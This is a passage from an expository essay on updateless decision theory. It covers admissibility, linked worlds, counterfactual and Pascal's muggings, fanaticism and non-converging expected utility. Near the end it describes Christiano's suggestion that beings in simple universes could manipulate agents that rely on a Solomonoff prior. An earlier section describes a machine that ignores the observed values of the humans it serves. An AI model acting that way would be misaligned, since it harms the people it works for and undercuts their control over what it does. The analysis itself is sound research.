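When the worlds form a continuum, most of them must get a weight of zero, and the agent can again accept the risk of a loss for nothing in return. The dart thrower could agree, for no payment, to give up $100 if the dart lands exactly on the middle line, because the expected cost would be zero. *Savage’s Axioms Make Dominated Acts Expected Utility Maxima* argues that this problem is unavoidable in the best-known foundation for subjective expected utility, Leonard Savage's framework. There, an agent has preferences over all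 acts, meaning every way of assigning outcomes to states. According to the essay, any agent whose preferences satisfy Savage's axioms is indifferent between some pair of acts even though one dominates the other. The essay does not conclude that rational agents should be indifferent in such cases, and it leaves open whether anyone can rule out this indifference without giving up the generality that made Savage's framework attractive.

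### How much admissibility rules out

With finitely many worlds and full support, an updateless agent's policy is admissible. A group of results known as *complete class theorems* implies that full support guarantees nothing further about the policy. Abraham Wald proved the original theorem in statistics in the 1940s, and David Pearce published a version for games in 1984. Battigalli (2026), in *Justifiability and Dominance*, remarks that Pearce discovered the result "for the last time", meaning that others had found it earlier but nobody needed to rediscover it after him.

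Battigalli illustrates the result with a player who has five actions and an opponent who has two. In the version below, the player's actions are policies and the opponent's moves are worlds.

| Policy | World 1 | World 2 | Weights on world 2 for which the policy is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 1 | 0 to ½ |
| B | 1 | 4 | ½ to 1 |
| C | 2 | 2 | none |
| E | 4 | 0 | only 0, tied with A |
| F | 1 | 1 | none |

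F is a bad choice because C is better in both worlds. No single policy dominates C, but tossing a fair coin between A and B gives an average of 2.5 in each world. This mixture dominates C, so C is not the best policy under any prior. The definition of admissibility therefore has to include mixtures. The agent never needs to randomize, since a mixture can have the highest expected utility only if every policy in it does.

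Battigalli's proof in effect sets up a game between a critic and a defender of some policy π. The critic names a mixture of policies, the defender names a prior, and the critic's score is the mixture's expected utility minus that of π. Suppose that for every mixture there is at least one world in which it does no better than π. Then if the critic goes first, the defender can put all the prior's weight on such a world, and the critic gains nothing. By John von Neumann's minimax theorem, the defender does equally well going first. So there is a single prior under which no policy or mixture of policies has higher expected utility than π.

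This prior may contain zeros. E is best only if world 2 has a weight of exactly zero, and it is not admissible, because A does as well in world 1 and better in world 2. Cheng and Börgers prove that if there are finitely many worlds and policies, every admissible policy has the highest expected utility under some full-support prior, meaning one that gives every world a positive weight. Their proof runs in the opposite direction from Battigalli's, starting from a policy that is not optimal under any full-support prior and constructing a mixture that dominates it.

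With two worlds, the result can be shown on a graph. Each policy is a point, with its utility in world 1 on the horizontal axis and its utility in world 2 on the vertical axis, and mixtures of policies fill in the area between the points. Policies with the same expected utility lie on a straight line whose slope depends on the weights. The best policy under a prior is where this line last touches the area as it moves up and to the right. The line slopes downward if both weights are positive, and it is vertical or horizontal if one of them is zero. The admissible policies make up the upper right edge of the area. With finitely many policies, that edge consists of straight segments that all slope downward, so a downward-sloping line can touch it at any point.

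A curved edge, which requires infinitely many policies, may become exactly vertical at one end, where only a vertical line touches it. For example, suppose a forecaster states a probability for heads and loses the square of the error. Stating zero is admissible, since any other number does worse in the world where the coin lands tails. But a forecaster who gives heads any positive weight *w* does best by stating *w* rather than zero. Cheng and Börgers also warn that their result can fail when the set of possible beliefs has infinitely many dimensions.

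The essay *Complete Class* presents these theorems as a more purely consequentialist foundation for decision theory than the better-known Dutch book arguments. The theorems give an agent a good reason to act as if it had some prior, but they don't help it choose one. For an agent that never updates, that choice permanently determines which admissible policy it follows.

How much this matters depends on the number of admissible policies. The puppies and rainbows example has only one, the policy that matches the world. It scores 100 in rainbow-world and 90 in puppy-world and dominates the other three, so an agent with any full-support prior chooses it. When one policy is best in every world, being admissible is the same as doing as well as possible in the true world.

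In most problems no policy is best in every world, and an admissible policy can be very bad in the true world. Suppose there are only two worlds and two policies, and one policy earns a cent more than the other in the rival world but $1 million less in the true world. Both policies are admissible. The agent chooses the policy that earns $1 million less in the true world if the rival world's weight *v* is more than 100 million times the true world's weight *w*, and a prior with full support can easily have such weights.

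An updater could make the same choice at first, but it would switch policies if it saw enough evidence against the rival world before it had to act. An updateless agent would also switch if the worlds were separable, but when they are linked, the evidence may not change its policy. In the original counterfactual mugging, both paying and refusing are admissible, and the updateless agent pays if it gave heads a prior weight above 1/101, even though it knows that the coin landed tails. *Geometric UDT* similarly warns that a machine that follows its original prior may completely ignore the actual values of the paper's puppy-loving humans, despite overwhelming evidence of what those values are.

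## When the agent gives up an improbable world for gains elsewhere

An updateless agent can know exactly which world it is in and still follow a policy that benefits a different one. This can happen when worlds are linked, because the agent uses its original weights to compare losses in one world with gains in another. If the true world has a small weight, the agent will accept very large losses there in return for small gains in a world that started with more weight.

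### What can link two worlds

Worlds are linked if the payoff in one depends on what the agent does, or would do, in another. In counterfactual mugging, Omega's prediction links the worlds.

Someone in one world could also simulate the agent in another world and act on the result. Dai's *Beyond Astronomical Waste* (2018) considers universes with far more computing power than ours. If they exist, some of them may contain simulations of our universe, and what people do here could then affect what happens there. Dai adds that our decisions could have such effects even without a step-by-step simulation. A larger universe might contain a halting oracle, a hypothetical device that can tell whether any given program will ever stop, and someone might ask it a question whose answer depends on our decisions. A superintelligent being might also work out by reasoning what we would decide.

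*Universes can specialize* (2026) describes how civilisations in different universes could trade on this basis. Each would simulate the others to find out what they value and who would cooperate, then produce whatever its own universe is best suited to making, for the benefit of cooperators everywhere. A commenter on the essay objects that one civilisation's actions can't change what the others do, so a civilisation that makes sacrifices for them loses. The reply is that the others can simulate it too, and can choose to cooperate only with civilisations that would do the same. Their conduct would then depend on its policy, just as Omega's payment depends on the agent's.

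An agent's values can also link worlds. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Commenting on MSR, Part 1* points out that most versions of consequentialism treat suffering as equally bad wherever it happens, even in places we can never receive information from. Distant universes that all exist are parts of one large world, not alternatives. But an agent could care about alternatives in the same way, and judge how well things have gone in one world partly by what it would have done in another.

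An agent can have a linked prior even if it lives in an ordinary world with no predictors or simulations. The prior only needs to include another world where a being rewards the agent for what it would do in the ordinary one, and the agent will never see any sign of that being.

### The price of a loss

Suppose one policy keeps everything the agent could have in the true world, which has weight *w*. Another policy accepts a loss L there and brings a gain G in a rival world of weight *v*. In all other worlds, the two policies do equally well. The difference in expected utility is then

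EU(accept the loss) − EU(keep everything) = vG − wL

so the agent accepts the loss exactly when

vG > wL

In counterfactual mugging, the weights are equal and G is a hundred times L, so the agent pays.

Suppose the true world has a weight of one in a million and the rival world has a weight of 0.1. A gain of one unit in the rival world adds 0.1 to expected utility, and a loss of L units in the true world subtracts L/1,000,000. The agent will therefore accept any loss below 100,000 units in the true world to gain one unit in the rival world.

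The condition contains only the original weights and the two payoffs, so the agent gives up just as much even if it is certain that it is in the true world. *Another attempt to explain UDT* makes the same point about counterfactual mugging, where learning that the coin landed tails does not change the agent's choice.

An updateless agent responds to evidence when worlds are separable, but the evidence drops out when they are linked. Suppose a history h occurs with probability *p* in the true world and *q* in the rival. If the worlds are separable, the agent's action at h can gain G in the rival only if h occurs there, so the agent compares vqG with wpL. Strong evidence for the true world means that *q* is far smaller than *p*, which makes the gain count for very little. If the worlds are linked, the rival can reward the agent for what it *would* do at h, even if h never occurs there. The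 factor *q* then drops out of the comparison, so the evidence no longer affects the choice.

If the loss occurs only at that one history, the agent compares vG with wpL, and a more detailed observation can make things worse by lowering p. If the true world produces the history only once in a thousand times, the agent will accept a loss a thousand times as large as it would if that world were certain to produce it, because under the prior the loss will probably never occur.

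In *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*, Abram Demski imagines that Omega returns every week to ask for another $100 because of the same coin toss. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would have paid the agent $10,000 for each week in which it would have paid the $100 on tails. Repeating the deal multiplies L and G by the same number, so an updateless agent that pays in the first week pays every week. After a hundred weeks it has lost $10,000. Demski suspects that many readers who would pay at first will by then feel foolish for giving up so much for a heads world that never existed. Paying in only some weeks doesn't help, since the expected utility falls between those of always paying and never paying.

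### Logarithmic and linear costs

An updater might also make a bad trade at first, but it would accept smaller losses as evidence accumulated. Suppose an act loses L in the true world, gains one unit in a rival world of weight 0.1, and changes nothing elsewhere. Before deciding, the agent watches the coin from the earlier example, which lands heads 70 per cent of the time in the true world and 50 per cent of the time in the rival. About 28 tosses typically multiply an updater's odds in favour of the true world by ten, which reduces the largest loss it will accept to a tenth of what it was.

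An updateless agent would do the same if the worlds were separable. But suppose the agent gains in the rival world from what it would do in the true world, regardless of the tosses it sees there. It would then accept the same loss in the true world after a thousand tosses as before the first.

| Weight of the true world | Typical number of tosses before an updater refuses to lose more than one unit | Loss below which the updateless agent accepts, however many tosses it sees |
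|---|---|---|
| One in a thousand | 56 | 100 |
| One in a million | 140 | 100,000 |
| One in a trillion | 308 | 100 billion |
| One in 10¹⁰⁰ | 2,770 | 10⁹⁹ |

Making the weight w ten times smaller delays the updater by another 28 tosses. It also makes the updateless agent willing to lose ten times as much, and evidence never reduces that amount. The updater's delay grows in proportion to the logarithm of 1/w, while the loss the updateless agent will accept grows in proportion to 1/w.

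The updater has this advantage because it gets evidence without giving up reward. When it had to give up reward to learn about the second slot machine, the number of plays it needed to make trying the machine worthwhile also grew with 1/w.

The largest losses in the table may never occur, because an agent can't lose more than it could achieve in the true world. But it can still lose all of that. If the most it could achieve there is 50,000 units, an agent that gave the true world a weight of one in a million will give up all 50,000 to gain a single unit in the rival world.

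### How much weight is enough

One might hope that some reasonably small weight would be enough to protect the true world from trades of this kind. Suppose that a loss of L in the true world brings a gain of *r* times L in every other world. The other worlds have a total weight of 1 − *w*, so the agent accepts the loss if

(1 − w) × rL > wL

L cancels, and the true world is safe only if

w ≥ r / (1 + r)

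If the two sides are equal, the agent is indifferent. The required weight depends only on how the gain compares with the loss:

| Gain in every other world for each unit lost in the true world | Weight the true world needs |
|---|---|
| 0.000001 | About one in a million |
| 0.01 | About 1 per cent |
| 1 | 50 per cent |
| 100 | About 99 per cent |

When *r* is 1, so that the other worlds gain as much as the true world loses, the true world needs half of all the weight. At most one world can have more than half, and in a broad prior probably none will. The last row has the same ratio of gain to loss as counterfactual mugging. To refuse such offers in the true world, an agent would have to start out about 99 per cent sure that this world is the true one. If *r* has no limit, no weight below one is enough.

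In the first row, the true world has a weight of one in a million, so the agent refuses to lose a dollar there if the gain in every other world is less than about a ten-thousandth of a cent. This is only slightly more protection than admissibility already guarantees, since an admissible agent won't lose the dollar if it gains nothing elsewhere.

These figures assume that every other world benefits. If only some do, the protection depends on their total weight, V, and the true world needs a weight of at least *r* × V. For example, a world with a weight of one in a million is safe from even trades as long as the worlds that could gain from its losses have a combined weight of no more than one in a million.

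### Lizard World

In Demski's best-known example of a troublesome link, Lizard World is inhabited by lizards who value updating for its own sake. They give a large reward to any agent whose policy matches an updater's, except in how it responds to the lizards' own offer. The exception is necessary because an updater would not change its behaviour on Earth to collect a reward in Lizard World. An updateless agent that gives Lizard World enough weight will refuse counterfactual muggings on Earth to collect the reward.

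The condition shows how large the reward must be. With a fair coin, a policy of paying Omega is worth $4,950 on Earth, averaged over heads and tails. If Earth has weight *e* and Lizard World has weight *z*, the agent refuses to pay when the reward R satisfies

z × R > e × 4,950

In Demski's version, the agent is equally likely to end up on Earth or in Lizard World, so any reward above $4,950 is enough.

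If Earth has almost all the weight and Lizard World has one in a million, the lizards must offer more than about $4.95 billion to stop the agent from making a deal worth $4,950 on average on Earth. An agent with these weights can ignore most strange worlds unless the stakes in them are enormous. But if Earth has a weight of one in a million and Lizard World has a weight of 0.1, a reward of about five cents is enough to stop the same deal.

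An agent that meets Omega after tails keeps its $100 because of the lizards. If the coin lands heads, the agent loses the $10,000 that Omega would have paid. But the lizards' preference for updating is arbitrary, and they could just as well reward something harmful however the coin lands. With the same weights of one in a million and 0.1, an agent on Earth will throw away $99,999 if the lizards pay a dollar to agents that would do so.

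The agent can do this while knowing that it is on Earth and predicting events there accurately, because it follows a policy that it chose partly for its benefits in another world. Demski also gives a religious version, with a 50 per cent chance of a Heaven where God rewards souls who did not follow the best updateless policy on Earth.

Demski uses the lizards to question the common claim that an updateless agent pays in counterfactual mugging. The claim assumes that nothing else in the agent's prior affects whether it should pay. Demski thinks this is implausible for the broad prior that a real agent needs. Such a prior may commit an updateless agent to obeying arbitrary instructions from beings that do not exist.

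One lizard world is enough to change the agent's policy only if no other worlds outweigh it. A broad prior will also contain worlds that reward the opposite behaviour, and whether these cancel out the lizard world is a separate question.

### Puppies and rainbows with nosy values

*Geometric UDT*, also by Demski, shows that values can do the same damage as lizards. In the first version of its example, people in each world care only about what the machine makes there, and the machine gives each world what its people value. In the second version, people who value puppies want the machine to make puppies in both worlds, and people who value rainbows want rainbows in both. Demski calls such values "nosy neighbors", a term from a researcher who goes by Diffractor.

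Assume that people care about the other world just as much as their own. The machine can still tell which world it is in, and it has the same four policies as before. If it always makes rainbows, rainbow-world scores 100 for its own rainbows and another 100 for those the machine would have made in puppy-world. If it always makes puppies, puppy-world scores 90 for its own puppies and another 90 for those the machine would have made in rainbow-world.

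| Policy | Rainbow-world | Puppy-world | Expected utility at even odds | Expected utility with puppy-world at one in a million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always make rainbows | 200 | 0 | 100 | 199.9998 |
| Always make puppies | 0 | 180 | 90 | 0.00018 |
| Make puppies in rainbow-world and rainbows in puppy-world | 100 | 90 | 95 | 99.99999 |
| Make puppies in puppy-world and rainbows in rainbow-world | 100 | 90 | 95 | 99.99999 |

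At even odds, the machine always makes rainbows. It fills the universe with them even if it finds itself in puppy-world and correctly concludes that the people there love puppies.

To see how much weight puppy-world needs, let that weight be *q*. Always making rainbows has an expected utility of 200(1 − *q*), and always making puppies has 180*q*. The policy that matches the world is worth 100(1 − *q*) + 90*q*, which is exactly halfway between them, so it is never better than both. The machine switches from rainbows to puppies when

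180q > 200(1 − q)

which means that *q* is greater than 10/19, or about 53 per cent. Below that weight, puppy-world gets nothing. Above it, puppy-world gets the full 180 and rainbow-world gets nothing.

The general threshold, *r*/(1 + *r*), gives the same answer. When the machine makes rainbows in puppy-world, puppy-world loses 90 and rainbow-world gains 100, so *r* is 10/9 and the threshold is 10/19. Puppy-world needed the same weight when the machine could observe nothing about humans. Nosy values therefore make the machine's evidence useless, even though the machine understands it perfectly.

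Even slightly nosy values can cause this. Suppose people in rainbow-world care about rainbows in puppy-world only a fraction *s* as much as about their own. Making rainbows in puppy-world then adds 100*s*(1 − *q*) to expected utility, and making puppies there adds at least 90*q*. If the two sets of values are equally nosy, the second figure is still 90*q* as long as the machine makes rainbows in rainbow-world. With *q* at one in a million, making rainbows adds more if *s* is above about 0.9 in a million. So the machine makes rainbows in puppy-world instead of puppies even if people in rainbow-world care about puppy-world only a millionth as much as about their own world.

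The sudden switch at 10/19 occurs because each extra puppy or rainbow is worth as much as the last. Suppose instead that value grows with the square root of the resources spent, so that spending four times as much only doubles the value. With fully nosy values, the machine would then make some puppies and some rainbows in both worlds, as long as puppy-world had any positive weight. But at a weight of one in a million, the machine would spend less than a trillionth of its resources on puppies, and puppy-world would score about 0.00016 out of a possible 180.

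Demski argues that people can care about what a machine would have done in a world that isn't real without believing that other possible worlds exist. Their own world only has to contain something that stands in for the other one, such as a detailed simulation of it. If mathematical statements are true or false, then mathematics itself contains a good enough description of both worlds. The Game of Life, for example, is a mathematical system in which simple rules make patterns spread across a grid. Anyone who cares about those patterns in the abstract, and not only about the ones on their screen, already has nosy values.

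Beliefs can produce the same effect even when values are not nosy. In Demski's example, an Omega in puppy-world simulates rainbow-world and creates or destroys puppies depending on what it sees. People in puppy-world then have a reason to care what the machine does in rainbow-world, even if they care only about the puppies around them.

Demski's practical concern is with people who hold two popular views, that a superintelligent machine should be updateless and that it must learn human values because nobody can write them down directly. The first version of the example suggests that these views are compatible, but the second shows that they can conflict. A simpler machine that just trusts whatever people tell it they want has the same problem, because it still has to learn by observation what they want.

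The designers could give nosy values a probability of zero, but Demski replies that human values may really be nosy. A commenter on the essay suggests changing the machine's goal to making its own output match the values it observes, rather than making all of reality match them. This would make the worlds separable again, but the machine would then ignore any concern people really do have for other worlds. Another commenter thinks the loss is not a mistake if people are truly indifferent to which world they are in, because always making rainbows is then the right choice. Demski accepts this if even odds are the best description of what people want, but not if the odds only reflect uncertainty about which values are true.

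### Trading away a small universe

Wei Dai noticed that the same reasoning might apply to people's own moral priorities. Dai's *Is the potential astronomical waste in our universe too small to care about?* (2014) starts from a change in cosmology. People once thought our universe might support unlimited computation, but according to the essay, the best current estimate is a limit on the order of 10¹²⁰ operations. "Astronomical waste" means the value lost if nobody ever uses the universe's resources.

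Dai imagines two people, Tom and Eve. Tom is a utilitarian who wants to maximize total welfare and cares almost as much about the distant future as about the present. Eve cares only about herself, and mostly about the near future. Both think the universe is equally likely to be small, with 10¹²⁰ operations, or large, with at least 3^^^3 operations (a finite number far too long to write out). They agree that if the universe turns out to be small, Tom will give Eve everything he owns, which is $1 million. If it turns out to be large, Eve will give Tom $100,000.

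Tom gladly accepts terms that look bad for him, because a large universe could contain so much more welfare that even a slightly better chance of it going well is worth more to him than anything he could do in a small one. Eve gladly accepts them too, since a dollar is worth about the same to her in either universe. When the universe turns out to be small, Tom loses everything.

Most people, unlike Tom and Eve, are unsure which moral view is right. The philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord suggested that such people imagine a Moral Parliament, in which each moral theory has delegates in proportion to how likely it is to be correct. Dai points out that the delegates would trade votes just as Tom and Eve trade money. Those who care about astronomical waste would give up their votes in a small universe for more votes in a large one. Since we now seem to live in a small universe, delegates who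 care little about astronomical waste should be in control.

Nobody made this deal, but as *Beyond Astronomical Waste* restates the argument, a utilitarian might think that they should have made it, and that it is therefore rational to behave as if they had. An agent that pays Omega without ever having promised to reasons the same way. *Universes can specialize* lists similar bargains that people might make before learning which universe they are in, and might still honour afterwards. One gives a person more power in futures where more is at stake by that person's own values, in exchange for less power in the others.

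Dai says in the comments that this conclusion made the Moral Parliament seem less plausible. But forbidding the delegates to trade also creates a problem, because a person may then choose an option even though every moral theory they take seriously ranks another option at least as high. Admissibility rules out the same kind of choice when options are compared across worlds instead of moral theories.

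According to another comment, if the parliament decides only one step at a time, it will miss trades between different times that every delegate would welcome. If it settles everything at the start, it can make those trades, but it is unclear how it could respond when the person learns more about ethics. The commenter suspects that it is better to settle everything at the start, with a plan that covers every way the person's moral views might change.

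Another comment is that the deal may be unnecessary. Suppose a philanthropist planned to split their money equally between causes that help people soon and causes that matter for the distant future. If they learn that the universe is small, they will move money to the first group anyway, because the distant future now has less to offer. Updating and the deal shift money in the same direction here, but the deal can shift more of it. An updater who still thought the distant future was the best cause would keep supporting it, whereas Tom, who thinks the same, has to give all his money to Eve.

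Tom's willingness to accept the bargain hardly depends on the odds being even. Suppose the value of a dollar to him is proportional to how much computation the universe can support. If the large universe supported only ten billion times as much computation as the small one, he would accept the deal as long as he gave the large universe a probability above one in a billion. If it supported 3^^^3 operations, he would accept at any positive probability that someone could write out in decimals.

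## Whether spreading weight widely exposes the agent to tiny probabilities of huge stakes

An updateless agent accepts a loss L in the true world whenever vG exceeds wL, so a large enough gain G can make up for any shortfall in the rival's weight. A prior that gives some weight to every possibility includes worlds with enormous stakes, and the agent may accept losses in the true world for the sake of gains in those worlds. Agents that update have a version of the same problem, and most of the literature is about them.

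### Pascal's mugging

Yudkowsky (2007), in *Pascal's Mugging*, imagines a stranger who demands five dollars and threatens, if refused, to use magic powers from outside our world to simulate and kill 3^^^^3 people. The arrows (^) are a notation for very large numbers. 3^^3 is 3 to the power 27, or about 7.6 trillion, and 3^^^3 is a tower of about 7.6 trillion threes, each one the exponent of the three below it. 3^^^^3 is far larger still.

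The stranger is almost certainly lying. But suppose the probability that the threat is real is a decimal point followed by enough zeros to fill a book as long as the Bible, and then a 1. Yudkowsky points out that multiplying this probability by 3^^^^3 deaths still gives roughly 3^^^^3 expected deaths, so an agent that minimizes expected deaths hands over the money.

Simplicity priors make this exposure hard to avoid. Solomonoff's prior halves a world's weight for every extra bit in the shortest program that produces it. A very short program can compute 3^^^^3, so a world with that many victims isn't much more complex than a world with five, and its weight isn't much lower. Yudkowsky would sooner doubt his own grasp of rationality than pay, but he couldn't satisfactorily explain what was wrong with paying. He worried that an artificial agent built to follow the calculation literally would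 pay, because it would have no sense that the result was absurd.

*Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) replaces the threat with a promise. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Blaise Pascal for his wallet and offers happy days of life in return. Pascal values the wallet's contents at one happy day and sets no limit on the value of additional happy days. He assigns a probability of 1 in 10 quadrillion to the mugger having magical powers and using them to keep whatever promise he makes. The mugger promises 1,000 quadrillion happy days, which is worth 100 days in expectation, so Pascal hands over the wallet. Every quantity in the offer is finite, so Pascal can't blame the paradoxes of infinity, as he had hoped to.

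### Fanaticism

Philosophers have generalized the problem beyond muggers. *In defence of fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2022) defines *fanaticism* as the view that, for any modest good and any probability above zero, there is some finite good large enough that getting it with that probability is better than getting the modest good for certain. In the paper's main example, a donor with $2,000 can either prevent one death from malaria for certain or fund research into computing with an exotic form of matter that will be common in the far future. The research has a tiny chance of making infinitely many blissful lives possible. If the value of lives adds up, the research has the higher expected value even when its chance of success is one in 10¹⁰⁰.

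In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) call a very similar view *recklessness* and show how reasonable steps can lead to it. A dying person has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to multiply the years by ten if the person accepts a 0.1 per cent cut in the probability of getting them, and keeps repeating the offer. After 50,000 trades, the ticket is good for 10⁵⁰'⁰⁰⁰ years but has less than a 1 in 10²¹ chance of working, and the person dies that night. *Tiny probabilities of great value*, an introduction for general readers, notes that stopping early would have given ten billion years with a probability above 99 per cent.

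Anyone who doesn't want to end up with the last ticket must either accept a *timid* theory or deny that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. A timid theory sometimes lets a person refuse an arbitrarily large increase in a payoff to avoid a slight fall in its probability. Beckstead and Thomas find all of these options unpalatable. They also point out that an agent that maximizes expected value is reckless exactly when it sets no upper limit on how valuable a payoff can be.

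Few philosophers have defended fanaticism for its own sake. Wilkinson defends it because he thinks rejecting it is worse. Rejecting it can, for example, make the right choice between two charities depend on what happened in ancient Egypt. Tarsney (2023), in *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, agrees that the intuitions against fanaticism are untenable in their full generality, but does not conclude that people must be fanatics. He recommends a middle position for people who find fanaticism counterintuitive, in which an agent may have incomplete preferences and so no settled ranking of some extreme gambles. The debate is still open, and Tarsney (2026), in *Small Probabilities and High Stakes*, reviews the arguments on both sides for morally motivated decisions.

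Uncertainty about whether fanaticism is right may also favour it. Bentham's Bulldog (2025), in *Fanaticism Dominates Given Moral Uncertainty*, contrasts fanaticism with views that ignore any risk below some threshold, such as one in a trillion. Beckstead and Thomas argue that someone who weighs both views by expected utility must act recklessly if they give recklessness any credence at all.

### When expected utility has no value

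A prior with infinitely many worlds can make matters worse than a single mugger does. Number the worlds 1, 2, 3 and so on, give world *k* a weight of 2⁻ᵏ, and suppose that a certain policy gains 3ᵏ there. World *k* then contributes

2⁻ᵏ × 3ᵏ = 1.5ᵏ

to the policy's expected utility. World 1 contributes 1.5, world 10 about 58, and world 20 about 3,300, although world 20 has a weight of only one in a million. All the worlds after the twentieth have a combined weight of about one in a million too, but their contributions add up to more than any finite number. The policy could cost the agent everything in the true world and still have an infinite expected utility.

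If the policy instead gains 3ᵏ in the even-numbered worlds and loses 3ᵏ in the odd-numbered ones, the running total goes −1.5, 0.75, −2.6, 2.4, −5.2 and keeps swinging more widely, so the policy has no expected utility. This happens because the stakes grow faster than the weights shrink. If the policy gained 1.5ᵏ in every world *k*, the contributions would shrink and their total would be 3.

de Blanc (2007), in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions*, proves that a very broad prior always has this problem if utility is computable and has no limit. His agent chooses a number to feed into an unknown machine and cares about the number that comes out. It gives positive weight to every computable rule that fits the inputs it has tried so far. He also assumes that some program can calculate a positive lower limit for each of these weights, as it can for weights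 that halve with every bit of program length.

The proof takes the largest number that any of the first *x* programs on a standard list outputs. No computable function bounds this maximum for all large *x*. For each program whose output is a new maximum, de Blanc constructs a rule for the machine that agrees with all the data so far and then delivers at least that much utility, in gains or losses. The weights of these rules can't shrink faster than a computable rate, but the utilities grow faster than any computable rate. Weight times utility is therefore at least one in absolute value infinitely often, so the sum does not converge. The construction works however many inputs the agent has already tried, so evidence does not solve the problem.

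de Blanc (2009), in *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI*, extends the result to whole policies for an agent that keeps interacting with its environment. If its utility depends on what it perceives and has no limit in either direction, no policy has an expected utility. The theorem also applies before the first observation, which is when an updateless agent chooses its policy, so such an agent would have no best policy to follow. de Blanc suggests that the agent could care about something other than its perceptions, use a utility function that no program can compute, or consider fewer worlds. The simplest approach, he thinks, may be to put a limit on utility.

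### What never updating adds

An updateless agent is no more vulnerable to an ordinary mugging than an updater with the same prior. A stranger makes the same demand whether he can carry out the threat or is bluffing, so the same history occurs in both kinds of world. Both agents weigh those worlds in the same proportions, as they do with the reports from the machine's imperfect sensor, and make the same choice.

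The updateless agent has an extra problem with linked worlds that its evidence has ruled out, because it never gives gains there less weight. After 1,000 tosses of the 70 per cent coin, with a fair coin in the rival world, an updater typically needs a gain there more than 10³⁵ times as large as before to accept the same loss, while an updateless agent needs no more than it did at the start.

So a rival can tempt an updateless agent with far less than 3^^^^3 lives, even with a gain that an updater in the same position would consider far too small. Evidence doesn't make the updater completely safe either, since 3^^^^3 divided by 10³⁵ is still overwhelmingly large.

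In Demski's essay on Lizard World, lizards reward agents for acting like updaters. A commenter doubted that only updateless agents could be swayed by such rewards. An updater might never eat an apple because it believes that a god who never intervenes will reward it after death for abstaining. Demski replied that an updateless agent faces both this problem and the one with the lizards. An updater's prior includes how likely the evidence would be if the god existed, so observations can count against the god. Its designers can also correct its estimates of how good various outcomes are. Neither observations nor these corrections change the prior weight of Lizard World, which is all that matters to an updateless agent.

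Fixed weights give the agent one kind of protection, because a mugger can't make an imaginary benefactor more influential by talking about it. If a stranger describes Lizard World, an agent that updates may consider it slightly more likely, but an updateless agent keeps the same weight on it. If the lizards' reward was large enough to matter, the updateless agent was already doing what they wanted before anyone mentioned them. But the agent's prior may already contain a being that rewards people for paying when they hear certain words, and a mugger who worked out the words could say them.

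### Whether opposite rewards cancel

A second commenter told Demski that Lizard World is a systematic problem only if the worlds that reward an act outweigh those that penalize it. Demski admitted overstating the case, but thought it unlikely that all the rewards and penalties would cancel out. Demski expects that unreal possibilities will often influence an agent with a broad prior more than what it knows about its actual situation, unless someone designs the prior with this problem in mind.

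Philosophers have long made a similar objection to Pascal's original wager, which recommends belief in God because even a small chance of an infinite reward outweighs any finite cost. They point out that there are many possible gods, and one of them might admit only atheists to heaven. Yudkowsky thinks this answer is adequate when every reward is infinite, because one can argue that the rewards are all the same size and cancel. Equal finite stakes cancel only if their weights match exactly. Suppose worlds that reward an act have a combined weight of 1.01 in a million, and worlds that punish it have one in a million. The difference is one in a hundred million. If the stakes were about a hundred times larger, the act would have as much expected value as it had at the original stakes with the punishing worlds ignored.

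There is also a reason to put more weight on an ordinary mugger keeping a promise to save lives than on the mugger doing the opposite. One commenter on Yudkowsky's post argued that paying is no more likely to save lives than to end them, just as typing a row of letters might anger the operators of a simulation or please them. Another replied that people keep their word more often than chance would suggest. Even if that tendency is much weaker in beings from outside the universe, a slight difference in weight is enough to favor paying when 3^^^^3 lives are at stake.

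This reason doesn't apply to unseen lizards, because they make no promises, so cancellation is more plausible for them. Suppose a million rival worlds share a combined weight of 0.1 equally, and each rewards or punishes a given act by one unit at random. Most of the rewards and punishments cancel, which typically leaves a weighted total of about 0.0001 instead of 0.1. If the true world has a weight of one in a million, the agent will then typically accept losses there of up to about 100 units, instead of 100,000. It will accept them only for acts that the rival worlds reward on balance, but an agent could do many costly things, and the rival worlds are likely to reward some of them.

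A simplicity prior puts most of its weight on a few simple worlds, so rewards and punishments cancel less than they would if the weight were spread evenly. If lizards who reward updating take 20 bits to describe and lizards who punish it take 23, the second group has one eighth of the first group's weight, and seven eighths of the expected reward is left over. A preference for simple descriptions may also favour certain kinds of conduct, because "do what an updater would do" is shorter than most of its alternatives.

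### The cost of pointing to Earth

Weighting worlds by simplicity also protects the true world to some extent. A being that rewards conduct on Earth has to know what Earth is like, so the shortest program for its world may have to contain a program for Earth. Suppose Earth's program is *n* bits long and has a weight of 2⁻ⁿ. If the being takes another 20 bits to describe, its world has about a millionth of Earth's weight. To sway the agent, the being would have to offer more than a million units for each unit the agent gives up on Earth.

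There are many possible beings of this kind, but under the usual way of coding programs, all the extensions of one program together have no more weight than the program itself. Earth's rivals may then together have as much weight as Earth, but not 100,000 times as much.

Demski thinks simplicity priors won't do much to rule out lizard worlds. The lizards' program wouldn't need to mention Earth, because a short rule such as "reward anyone who refuses counterfactual muggings" could cover many worlds at once. If the total reward is limited, the lizards may have to divide it. One unit of reward spread equally over a million worlds would add only a millionth of a unit for complying on Earth. But Demski adds that the lizards could reward only agents that comply everywhere, so the whole reward would depend on what the agent does on Earth.

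### Deliberate influence from simple worlds

The lizards are an arbitrary invention, but some beings might have a reason to act like them. A short program can produce a whole universe, which may contain intelligent life. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, has suggested that such beings could deliberately influence anyone who relies on Solomonoff's prior, which gives their universe a high weight because it is simple. If they work out that agents in other universes use this prior to make important decisions, they can make something in their own universe produce the observations those agents expect.

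To influence an updater, manipulators must predict its observations correctly until they want to mislead it. They lose weight with every mistake, and after enough mistakes the updater ignores them. They can influence an updateless agent through a linked reward without predicting its observations, because they only have to work out its policy and reward it for doing what they want.

These beings also weaken the argument from cancellation. Random worlds may favor different actions and so cancel out, but beings with similar aims would reward the same actions. If other beings want the opposite and offer competing rewards, the result depends on the weights of each group's universes and the resources it can put into rewards.

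An updateless agent has some protection against threats. Beings who predict that it will refuse gain nothing by threatening it, as with the blackmailer who releases a virus only if the victim is likely to pay. But refusing an offered reward forfeits it, and accepting has the higher expected utility if the agent gives the offer enough prior weight.

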